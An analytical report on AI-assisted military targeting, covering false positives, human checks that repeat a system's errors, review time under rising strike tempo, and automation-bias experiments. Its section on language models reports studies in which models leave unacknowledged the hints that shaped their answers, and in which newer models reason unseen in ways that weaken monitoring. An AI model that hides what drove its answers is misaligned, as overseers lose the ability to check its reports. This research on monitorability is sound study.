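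Pollanen also compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, where a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 features. In the neighbourhood under lighter surveillance, each feature has a 0.5% chance of matching, and the system flags about 1,400 people. Heavier surveillance in the other raises the chance to 2%, and the system flags about 32,300 people. Real systems weigh features unequally, so these figures illustrate how surveillance can increase false matches but do not estimate any army's errors.

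### Outcomes that nobody learns

Measuring a system's false-positive rate or correcting a badly calibrated score requires knowing the right answers. Wolf puts establishing the false-positive rate first among the precautions for systems that use combined proxy features. In peacetime uses, the right answers usually become known, as when a bank finds out who failed to repay. After an air strike, an image may show that a roof has collapsed but often reveals little about what was under it.

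Suppose a force attacks 100 people whom a system scored at 0.9. The force later learns who 20 of them were, all fighters, because an armed group publishes notices for its dead. It has no comparable way to find out about the other 80, so its record of 20 correct out of 20 could come from a system that was right about 90 of the 100 people or about only those 20.

AI identifications of objects are easier to verify than those of people. A munitions store may keep exploding after a strike, and ground troops may later inspect the building. A force can also test a system on captured records or on vehicles it has identified by other means. These checks are useful, but they cover the cases where the truth was easy to establish, and errors may be more common in the rest.

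The lack of verified answers does more harm when a system's outputs are used in their place. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that systems that adapt to a new setting by training on their own high-confidence outputs multiply false positives when those outputs are wrong. The same could happen if a database records approved targets as confirmed ones and the system is retrained on it. Viveros Álvarez adds that an advertised success rate can mislead when a system keeps learning from changing data, because the figure may describe an earlier version.

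### Checks that repeat the first answer

Wolf distinguishes two ways a human reviewer can check a system's output. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the data the system used and asks whether the result seems right. Alternatively, the reviewer can apply a feature the system has not used. The difference matters because a second check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the system's.

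In the invented example, the system flags 75,500 people. Suppose a second check passes 90% of fighters and 10% of non-fighters. If its errors are independent of the system's, meaning that it rejects wrongly flagged non-fighters as reliably as any others, it passes 24,300 fighters and 4,850 non-fighters. A check that merely repeats the system's calculation passes all 75,500 people. Many real checks probably fall between these two cases, and the third row of the table assumes one that passes 60% of the wrongly flagged people.

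| Second check | Fighters still flagged | Others still flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| Repeats the first | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| Shares some of its errors | 24,300 | 29,100 | 46% |
| Independent errors | 24,300 | 4,850 | 83% |

A reviewer can repeat a system's error by relying on the same data. For example, a system might flag a taxi driver because the driver's phone is often near fighters' phones. The reviewer opens the file, sees the same phone records and also finds them suspicious. Both judgements are based on one fact, which has an innocent explanation that someone who knows the taxi rank could have quickly provided.

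Wolf's example of an additional feature is the target's sex, which Lavender's operators reportedly checked to confirm that a proposed target was male. In the invented territory, if half of the 48,500 wrongly flagged people were women and all the fighters were men, this check would raise the share of fighters among proposed targets from 36% to 53%. If the system had already learned to give women very low scores, almost everyone wrongly flagged would be a man, and the check would have almost no effect.

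A check can be useful even when it relies on the same data as the system. A person looking at a photograph makes different mistakes from a computer-vision model and may see at once that the "rocket launcher" is a drainpipe. But if the photograph is two years old, it will mislead them both. More data of the same kind does not make the check independent. People's habits persist from one day to the next, so by Pollanen's rough estimate a year of daily observations can provide only about as much information as six independent ones.

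The best independent check in the table rejects 2,700 real fighters and requires staff and time. Wolf regards this as a real military disadvantage that a force may weigh against the civilians spared.

### Fluent answers from language models

If a language model is connected to the targeting software, the officer can ask it why the warehouse ranks first. The reply might be that a lorry made three visits, that a phone linked to an enemy unit registered nearby, and that a launch site is within two kilometres. This may be plausible text that has little to do with how the software ranked the warehouse, even though it reads like an analyst's reasoning. Woodcock and Dorsey report that both Claude and xAI's Grok have been part of Maven. They stress that these models generate text by statistical inference and can confidently present inaccurate information as true.

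*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested how closely models' stated reasons match what influenced their answers by planting misleading hints in the questions. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not mention it. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. A military equivalent of the hint might be a note in a target file that a general already believes a warehouse is a drone store.

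Reading a model's full reasoning would therefore help users check its outputs, but they can't always see it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares vendors' documentation, reports that OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. These are commercial terms, and military versions may differ.

A model's written reasoning does not necessarily reflect the computation behind its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats whether the reasoning reflects that computation and whether a monitor can detect a bad influence as separate questions. In one experiment, a monitor could tell which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change.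 A headquarters may therefore be able to detect a bad influence without understanding it, but it would need the answer given without the hint for comparison.

The newest models' written reasoning is even less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some have weakened faster than AISI anticipated. One of the weakening properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student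 about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Ranking targets is a different task from competition mathematics, but a model that can do that much reasoning unseen could also weigh a list of targets without leaving an account that anyone could check.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a language model's stated confidence as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the question, so asking the model how sure it is does not settle the matter either. The useful part of its reply is the source material the officer can open and read independently, such as the dated report of the lorry's third visit.

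### Practical judgement with a system nobody can inspect

If armed forces use opaque systems even so, commanders need a way to decide when to rely on them. Wood and Rebera draw on virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that puts good character and trained perception before rules. They think an experienced commander recognises what matters in a situation in ways that nobody can fully write down. For example, a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to detect that the soldier is bathing, a fact that might make a commander hesitate to attack. Wood and Rebera propose that commanders use the same trained perception to judge the system itself.

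On one view, the default should be not to deploy an opaque system, but exceptions are justified because judgement is a finite resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up. For example, a commander might be coping with an enemy build-up but expect to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. If simpler software is not enough and none of her colleagues has time to spare, she may hand some work to an opaque system, such as sorting intelligence or intercepting incoming missiles, to save her judgement for decisions that need it more. It follows that anyone who delegates in this way and ends the day with more than a little judgement left has delegated too soon.

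The commander should also get to know the system the way a handler gets to know an animal. With practice, the handler notices small signs that the animal is unsure or near its limits. This plausibly explains how people can use something well without understanding how it works.

Judging a system's reliability from experience works less well for target nominations than for many other tasks. A handler whose dog signals explosives can soon find out whether there are any, but a commander who never learns who was in a targeted building may become familiar with how the system behaves without learning how reliable it is. Frequent retraining makes this harder, because last month's experience was with a different model. Experience seems most useful for jobs with quick and visible results, such as missile interception.

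It also relies on people knowing their own limits. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studied people solving problems with AI. On one problem, participants' confidence in their checking was 80.0%, but their accuracy was 47.8%. This is only one problem, and commanders have training that the participants lacked. Wood and Rebera look to the chain of command when people misjudge their limits, arguing that a superior who knows that a subordinate lacks the judgement should take the decision away. They admit they have no sure remedy for the loss of a skill that commanders always delegate first, and they present their account as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards.

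Disputing an AI system's output takes judgement, and probably more than approving it does. A commander who plans to use up their capacity for judgement by the end of the day will have none left to dispute a target nomination that looks slightly wrong at midnight.

### What one can ask an analyst

Commanders have always acted on sources they could not inspect. Nobody can look inside an analyst's brain, analysts often protect their informants, and people also give reasons that are not how they reached their conclusions. If a commander may trust an analyst despite these limits, it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

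The comparison with a human analyst rebuts the demand that commanders understand how a model works internally, but it is less convincing about disputing an output. A commander can ask the analyst who says the warehouse holds drones, "Who told you, and when? Could your two sources be the same person? What would you expect to see if it were a bakery?" If the analyst hasn't thought of the last question, a good analyst goes back to the video, calls the unit that filmed the street, and returns with a changed opinion or a better reason for the old one. An analyst will also have to answer for a careless report.

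An officer can do none of this with a score of 0.91. A language model will respond to all of the questions, but its responses are useful only if they lead to evidence the officer can examine, or to a search for new evidence.

AI systems are easier to test than human analysts in some ways. A technician can remove one informant's report from the data and run the system again to see whether the warehouse still ranks first, whereas an analyst cannot deliberately forget the report. The technician can also run the system on a thousand past cases with known answers, which would be impractical with an analyst. Both procedures are ways of disputing an output, but they need access, skill and time that a headquarters may not have during an attack.

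In practice, an analyst often passes the system's nominations to the commander. If that analyst has opened the sources and looked for other evidence, the commander can question someone who knows the case and has treated the system's score as just one consideration. But an analyst with thirty more nominations to get through in the same hour may only be able to tell the commander that the system scored this one 0.91.

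## How a faster flow of targets reduces the time for each decision

An analyst with thirty target nominations to review in an hour has two minutes for each. Software that finds targets faster can shorten that time by sending more targets to the same people, or lengthen it by taking over work they used to do. The effect depends largely on how many extra targets the force takes on, which most published figures on speed leave out.

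### What the published figures measure

The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later said that the team could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell (Breaking Defense, 2025).

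These figures come from exercises in which soldiers worked through simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets. They measure how much work a small team could process, but not how well it would have judged real targets.

The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour also describes capacity, and nobody has shown that a force has reached it. Probasco describes it as something army leaders hope for, and counts both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls it the "ultimate goal". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that AI can reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts the figure to one decision every 3.6 seconds and treats Cooper's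 statement as apparent confirmation that US forces have reached that rate, but he gave no number of decisions and did not name the processes.

In a statement to Congress, the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven and a companion data platform with cutting "targeting timelines from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The same statement says the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours, which suggests that "seconds" applies to some steps and not to the whole targeting cycle.

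Counts of targets struck measure use. Officials still give the White House figure for the Iran war, more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley repeated it at a conference in September 2026. CSIS gives more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day. The monitoring group Airwars supplies the official counts for two earlier campaigns.

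| Campaign and period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, first 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| US in Iran, first 12 days | 5,500 | about 460 |
| US in Iran, first 38 days | over 13,000 | about 340 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 16 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | 75 |

A rate of 340 targets a day is about 14 an hour around the clock. The fastest multi-day rate with an official figure is about 21 an hour, based on the 2,000 targets in 96 hours that Stanley cited in testimony for a lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. None of these sources gives the number of target packages that staff reviewed per hour, which must have been higher than these rates if staff rejected any.

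There is no complete total for the war since then. Central Command announced about 140 targets in one round of strikes in July (Israel National News, *CENTCOM*, 2026). But most US strikes in the two months to mid-November went unannounced, according to an NBC News report cited in *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026).

It is also hard to tell how much of the pace is due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's count a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) describes the same day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack that opened the 2003 Iraq war. If US forces managed an attack more than half as large in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold figure can't describe the most they could strike in a day, though it may describe how fast staff could develop new targets. An opening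 day depends heavily on lists drawn up beforehand, and the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and Al-Monitor (2026) presents Maven's central role in the pace as an assumption.

### Minutes per target

With a fixed number of reviewers, more targets mean less time to review each one. In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers working a ten-hour shift have 12,000 minutes in total. That allows 120 minutes per target if 100 targets arrive, but only 12 if 1,000 arrive. If an analyst and a legal adviser must both review each of the 1,000 targets, each has six minutes per target.

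One commander who approves all 1,000 in the same shift has 36 seconds for each, including any time spent asking a question and waiting for the answer. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 a day, a single approver would have about 105 seconds. In Iran, several officers probably shared the approvals and had settled many of them before the war, so this figure is not an estimate of the time they actually spent on each.

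Averages also hide that a sensible commander would spend more time on the harder targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are radars in open desert that need ten seconds each. That leaves 27,000 seconds for the other 100, or four and a half minutes each instead of 36 seconds. But somebody has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and a building containing an unrecorded clinic would look easy.

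Drew Cukor estimated that only 3% of staff time used to go on analysis, which implies that software could take over most of the work of the old 2,000-person cell. That 3% still equals 60 people analysing full time. A team of 20 that matches the old cell's output would therefore have at most a third as much time to analyse each target, even if software did all of the assembling. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about that particular cell. If the true share was 1%, the smaller team could have as much time for each target as the old cell did.

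### Delays before the limit

Dividing minutes by targets assumes that targets arrive at a convenient rate. When they arrive at random, a backlog forms well before the reviewers reach their limit. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay in the simplest case:

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of targets that arrive per hour, μ (mu) is the average number that a reviewer can check per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a target's arrival to the end of its check. The formula assumes that one reviewer takes targets in the order they arrive, and that targets arrive randomly and independently of one another. It also assumes that the length of a check varies randomly, with many short checks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and that the rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

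Suppose the reviewer can check six targets an hour, at ten minutes each on average.

| Arrivals per hour | Average delay | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 59 |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 5.9 an hour adds 18% to the work and multiplies the delay by ten. The reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. With hardly any idle time left, the backlog from one burst is still there when the next begins. The queue would take weeks to reach an average of 59, so there might be little warning in the first few shifts.

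In real queues, unlike this one, targets may arrive in batches, for instance when a drone's footage comes in, and that makes delays longer. Staff can also take urgent targets first, which shortens the wait for those targets but lengthens it for the rest. Long delays are also harmful because the evidence ages while the file waits. If a vehicle was outside a warehouse ten hours ago, the reviewer can infer little from that about who is there now.

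When more than six targets arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. At eight an hour, the backlog grows by about two an hour and reaches roughly 20 by the end of a ten-hour shift. The force then has to drop targets, add reviewers or spend less time checking. A second reviewer working at the same speed would bring the average delay down to 18 minutes, with each check still taking ten. Cutting the average check from ten minutes to six would reduce the delay to 30 minutes without extra staff. A headquarters that monitors only delays would regard either change as a solution, even though the second gives reviewers less time for each target.

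When targets arrive almost as fast as reviewers can check them, even a small cut in checking time is tempting. At 5.9 arrivals an hour, shortening the average check from ten minutes to nine reduces the average delay from ten hours to about 78 minutes. This can happen without anyone deciding to stop verifying targets, if each reviewer skips whatever takes the last minute, which may be opening a second source.

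AI can raise both the rate at which nominations arrive (λ) and the rate at which reviewers can assess them (μ). Software that spots more possible targets raises λ, while software that shows every source for a nomination, with its date, on one screen raises μ. If λ grows faster than μ, reviewers are under more time pressure than before, even though every tool works as intended.

### Where the saved time goes

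Suppose software cuts the time needed to assemble a target file from a day to a minute. The commander gains the rest of that day for thinking only if nothing else takes it up.

Competition with the enemy may reduce the time for each decision. Military planners often describe combat as a race between two sides to observe, orient, decide and act, a loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd made famous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe the hope that AI will speed up and improve this loop. Cooper praised AI in the Iran war for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. In such a race, an hour of deliberation delays a side as much as an hour lost to a slow radio link, and if both sides buy faster software, neither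 gains time to deliberate.

Some targets also move away before they can be attacked. In 2000, long before Maven, the head of the US Air Combat Command, John Jumper, wanted to destroy newly detected targets within "single-digit minutes". When assembling the file on a target took a day, a mobile missile launcher was gone before anyone could approve an attack on it. With faster software, the file is ready while the launcher is still there, and the commander has perhaps ten minutes to decide. Adding these short decisions lowers the average time per decision, even if the staff take as long as before over fixed targets such as bridges and bunkers.

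Pressure for output can also speed up the flow of targets. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, judged Maven's developers by the efficiency of targeting rather than by whether they met technical milestones. That was a sensible way to get useful software, but efficiency rises when the same staff process more targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Washington Post that checks must be in place as the tempo of a war and the pressure to find more targets increase.

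Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes this pressure has already affected decisions. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that operators had very little time to review target packages, though he gave no measurements. One source in the Washington Post's report said that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who keep the target database current. Three said that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign, although the military was sending in more analysts. These accounts are anonymous and tentative, and were given after the strike on the school at Minab, but they describe the same situation as the queue example, in which targets arrive faster than people can check them. Reports of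 reviews lasting seconds in Gaza also suggest that this pressure affects decisions.

Removing one bottleneck can also create demand to remove the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up, and they propose using AI for that too. This is plainly right from a logistics standpoint, but while a battery waits for shells, its headquarters has time to look at the next target again. Nobody plans for that time because it is an unintended result of the delay.

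At a faster pace, a force also carries out more attacks before it learns from the early ones. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing tasks. Suppose a force takes three days to discover that its database mislabels a certain type of building. By then it would have attacked about 50 targets at 16 a day, or about 1,000 at 340 a day. Only some of those attacks would rest on the mistake, but their number grows with the pace.

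### How speed can buy time

Slow preparation can also leave a commander little time to think, and software can help by shortening it. If a missile launcher will leave in an hour and the staff need 50 minutes to locate it, find an aircraft and estimate the damage, the commander has ten minutes to decide. If software does that work in five minutes, the commander has 55. That is enough time to send a drone for another look, question the analyst or wait for a family to walk past. Commanders may gain the most from this in time-sensitive attacks, where they are most rushed.

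Tools that shorten the time between decision and attack also help, because the commander gives up less by waiting to decide. A force that needs an hour's notice to attack has to commit itself an hour ahead, on the facts as they stand then, while one that can attack within a minute can keep watching until the decision has to be made.

The same reasoning applies to planned attacks. The US air planning cycle takes 72 hours, and a building can change hands in that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could shorten the cycle considerably while maintaining quality and human judgement. A plan made 12 hours ahead would use newer information than one made three days ahead. They study tools that do not yet exist, so their work shows that the steps could go faster but does not test whether a faster cycle would preserve human judgement.

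Delay can also lead to deaths on the commander's own side. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general's claim that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew that knows where the missiles are has less reason to fire on mere suspicion. Stanley argues in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* that people and machines make different mistakes and that each can catch the other's, even at a higher pace. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, grants that such tools may reduce the mental burden on users, but warns that judgement becomes "procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

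US commanders in Iran also did not simply attack as fast as their software allowed. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that after the first three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, well below the opening day. In July, Cooper advised halting a two-week round of strikes because they had reached the limit of their usefulness and most of the designated targets had already been hit, according to Axios reporting cited in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). But Cooper was judging a whole campaign, and a commander can think hard about whether to continue a campaign and still have very little time for each target in it.

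The argument that working faster leaves more time for judgement is sound as long as the number of targets stays about the same. Suppose that, for the 20 reviewers, gathering information used to take 90 of the 120 minutes available for each target, which left 30 minutes to judge it. Software then cuts the gathering to ten minutes.

| Targets per shift | Minutes available per target | Gathering | Judging |
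|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without the software | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 100, with it | 120 | 10 | 110 |
| 300, with it | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 600, with it | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000, with it | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The force can triple its output without reducing the time for judging each target. If it only doubles its output, it can give each target 50 minutes of judgement, so up to a point it can handle more targets and also give each one more thought. Beyond 300 targets, every extra one takes time from the others. The software is the same in all four rows, and the difference comes from a decision about volume, which a commander could make openly by limiting the number of nominations per shift.

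### How to tell which has happened

A force could check its own records to see whether it has used the saved time to judge each target or to process more targets. The most direct measure is the time a reviewer actively spends on each target, before and after the software is introduced. The interval between nomination and approval is a poor substitute because it includes waiting. In the queue example, at 5.9 arrivals an hour, about ten hours would pass between nomination and approval, and the reviewer would spend ten minutes of that on the check.

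If reviewers use the time saved by a faster system to examine targets more carefully, they should spend at least as long on each target as before, and noticeably longer on hard cases than on easy ones. They should also open more of the underlying sources. Commanders should postpone more attacks, ask for more second reviews and cancel more approvals when new facts come in. If the time saved is used to process more targets, each reviewer will handle more of them and spend less time on each, and second reviews will become rarer as the shift gets busier.

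The share of targets that commanders reject may fall because they are rushed, or because better software sends them fewer bad nominations. An inspector could distinguish between these causes by giving a random sample of approved targets to a new team with no deadline. If that team rejects many of them on the same evidence, the commanders probably needed more time.

Officials have published strike totals, user numbers and the amount of text the language models process, which peaked at about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) in a day. Recording how many minutes reviewers spend on each target would take no more effort, since they already work on a system that can log when they open and close a file.

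## When people follow or reject a machine's advice

Reviewers who have enough time to assess a target nomination may still not judge it on its merits. People sometimes accept a recommendation because a machine made it, and sometimes reject one for the same reason. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it should be followed.

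Automation bias can make people act wrongly or fail to act. Suppose an officer watches workers carry bread out of a warehouse but approves an attack on the building because the system has labelled it a drone store. Psychologists call this an error of commission. If the officer overlooks a school bus driving into the target area because no alert has appeared, that is an error of omission.

A single decision rarely shows whether someone relies on a system too much or too little. If a system identifies 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly and an officer working alone identifies 80 correctly, the officer does well to accept the system's answer when unsure, even though it will sometimes be wrong. To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, researchers need to know when the system's advice was wrong and what people would have decided without it. Records of real attacks seldom contain either fact,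 so most of the direct evidence comes from experiments.

### Why a reliable system's errors are hard to catch

Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes checking each of 200 nominations. If one in five is wrong, the analyst finds an error about every 50 minutes, and each error is a reminder to keep looking. If only one in 200 is wrong, finding it could take up to 33 hours. Because nearly every check confirms the nomination, the analyst may well stop opening the sources before reaching the bad one.

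A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The more accurate system may still do less harm overall. If the analyst catches 36 of the poorer system's 40 errors but misses the better system's only error, four errors get through with the poorer system and one with the better. But the review of the better system has prevented no errors, and a force that counts on it as a safeguard is relying on the software alone. This becomes dangerous when the input includes something new, such as a type of building missing from the training data, and the software starts to make more errors than the analyst has learned to expect.

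### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle such advice. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. To match the cadets, they chose civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

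Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. Each participant then identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. For the first five, participants could see enough to work out the right answer. The last five were harder because one of the three features was hidden.

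After answering, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether the advice was correct. Participants in the ninth condition received no advice.

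The main results come from the easy rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. But both percentages in that row are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The researchers also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, on only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. They estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are about twice the percentages in the row because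 the AI was wrong in roughly half of the rounds. They better show how often people follow wrong advice when they get it.

The figure of about 45% for both groups is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion, which seems to include cases where the person's first answer was already right. If the AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds, 229 failures to switch would mean that they ignored correct advice 89% of the time. But cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. At that rate, their first answer would have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and they would have had no reason to switch.

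That leaves about 59 rounds in which cadets needed the advice, and they refused it in about 30 of them, or roughly half. This estimate is rough because it assumes that cadets did as well under time pressure as in practice. Refusals of good advice would then still outnumber acceptances of bad advice, but by 30 to 20 rather than 229 to 20. The measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

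Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%). Neither factor made much difference to civilians. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of switching for both groups, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

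The researchers think that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but the design cannot show this because the two groups took the survey three years apart. The civilians took it in 2022, before most people had used tools such as ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That is reasonable for the recognition task, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI could have changed a good deal in that time.

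Skill at the task is a more serious problem for the comparison. Civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias in civilians may have been sensible. A gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

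The stakes in the survey were far lower than in an attack. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for finishing, however well they did. Fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The study also could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) provides the civilian data. It surveyed 9,000 adults, using representative samples from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and samples of city dwellers in China and Russia. Over-reliance on AI followed a curve resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. If that is right, a short introduction to AI could leave some people relying on it more than they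 should. The survey provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both of its quiz questions about AI.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

Approving an attack involves more than identifying an aircraft, and *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examines a situation closer to the real decision. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily on advice from human intelligence officers than on advice from the system. The difference was greatest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.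 The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, though Shereshevsky stresses the limits of a single study. It is less clear whether the study shows algorithm aversion. Being less willing to strike on a machine's advice counts as aversion only if that advice deserved as much trust as the officers' advice, and participants may have trusted the officers too much. Hesitating over a strike that would kill many civilians is also not obviously a mistake.

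The effect of the extra detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. But if the gap closed because people approved more of the machine's strikes, that alone would not show that they had thought harder, since a wrong recommendation can come with a persuasive explanation.

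*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment on decisions to shoot. The researchers asked 81 Australian officer cadets to imagine operating a remote gun to protect a patrol 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot the person who appeared. That person carried either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those that computer-vision software produces, and others had no labels.

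The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets decided correctly, even though some of the decisions were hard. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in one set of clips cadets were right about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken shots at people with cameras, but the cadets seem to have relied on their own eyes.

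The organisers had told participants that labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored the labels. The sample was also small. One estimate of the effect of correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and then received a robot's opinion. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random and so gave no information about the target. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance raised trust only modestly.

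Both results make sense if people rely on advice mainly when they doubt their own perception. The Australian cadets could watch the person in the clip and seemed confident about what they saw, while Holbrook's participants worked with uncertain images. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, a commander is more likely to defer to a label such as "probable member" of an armed group, which no picture can confirm, than to a yellow box around a tank.

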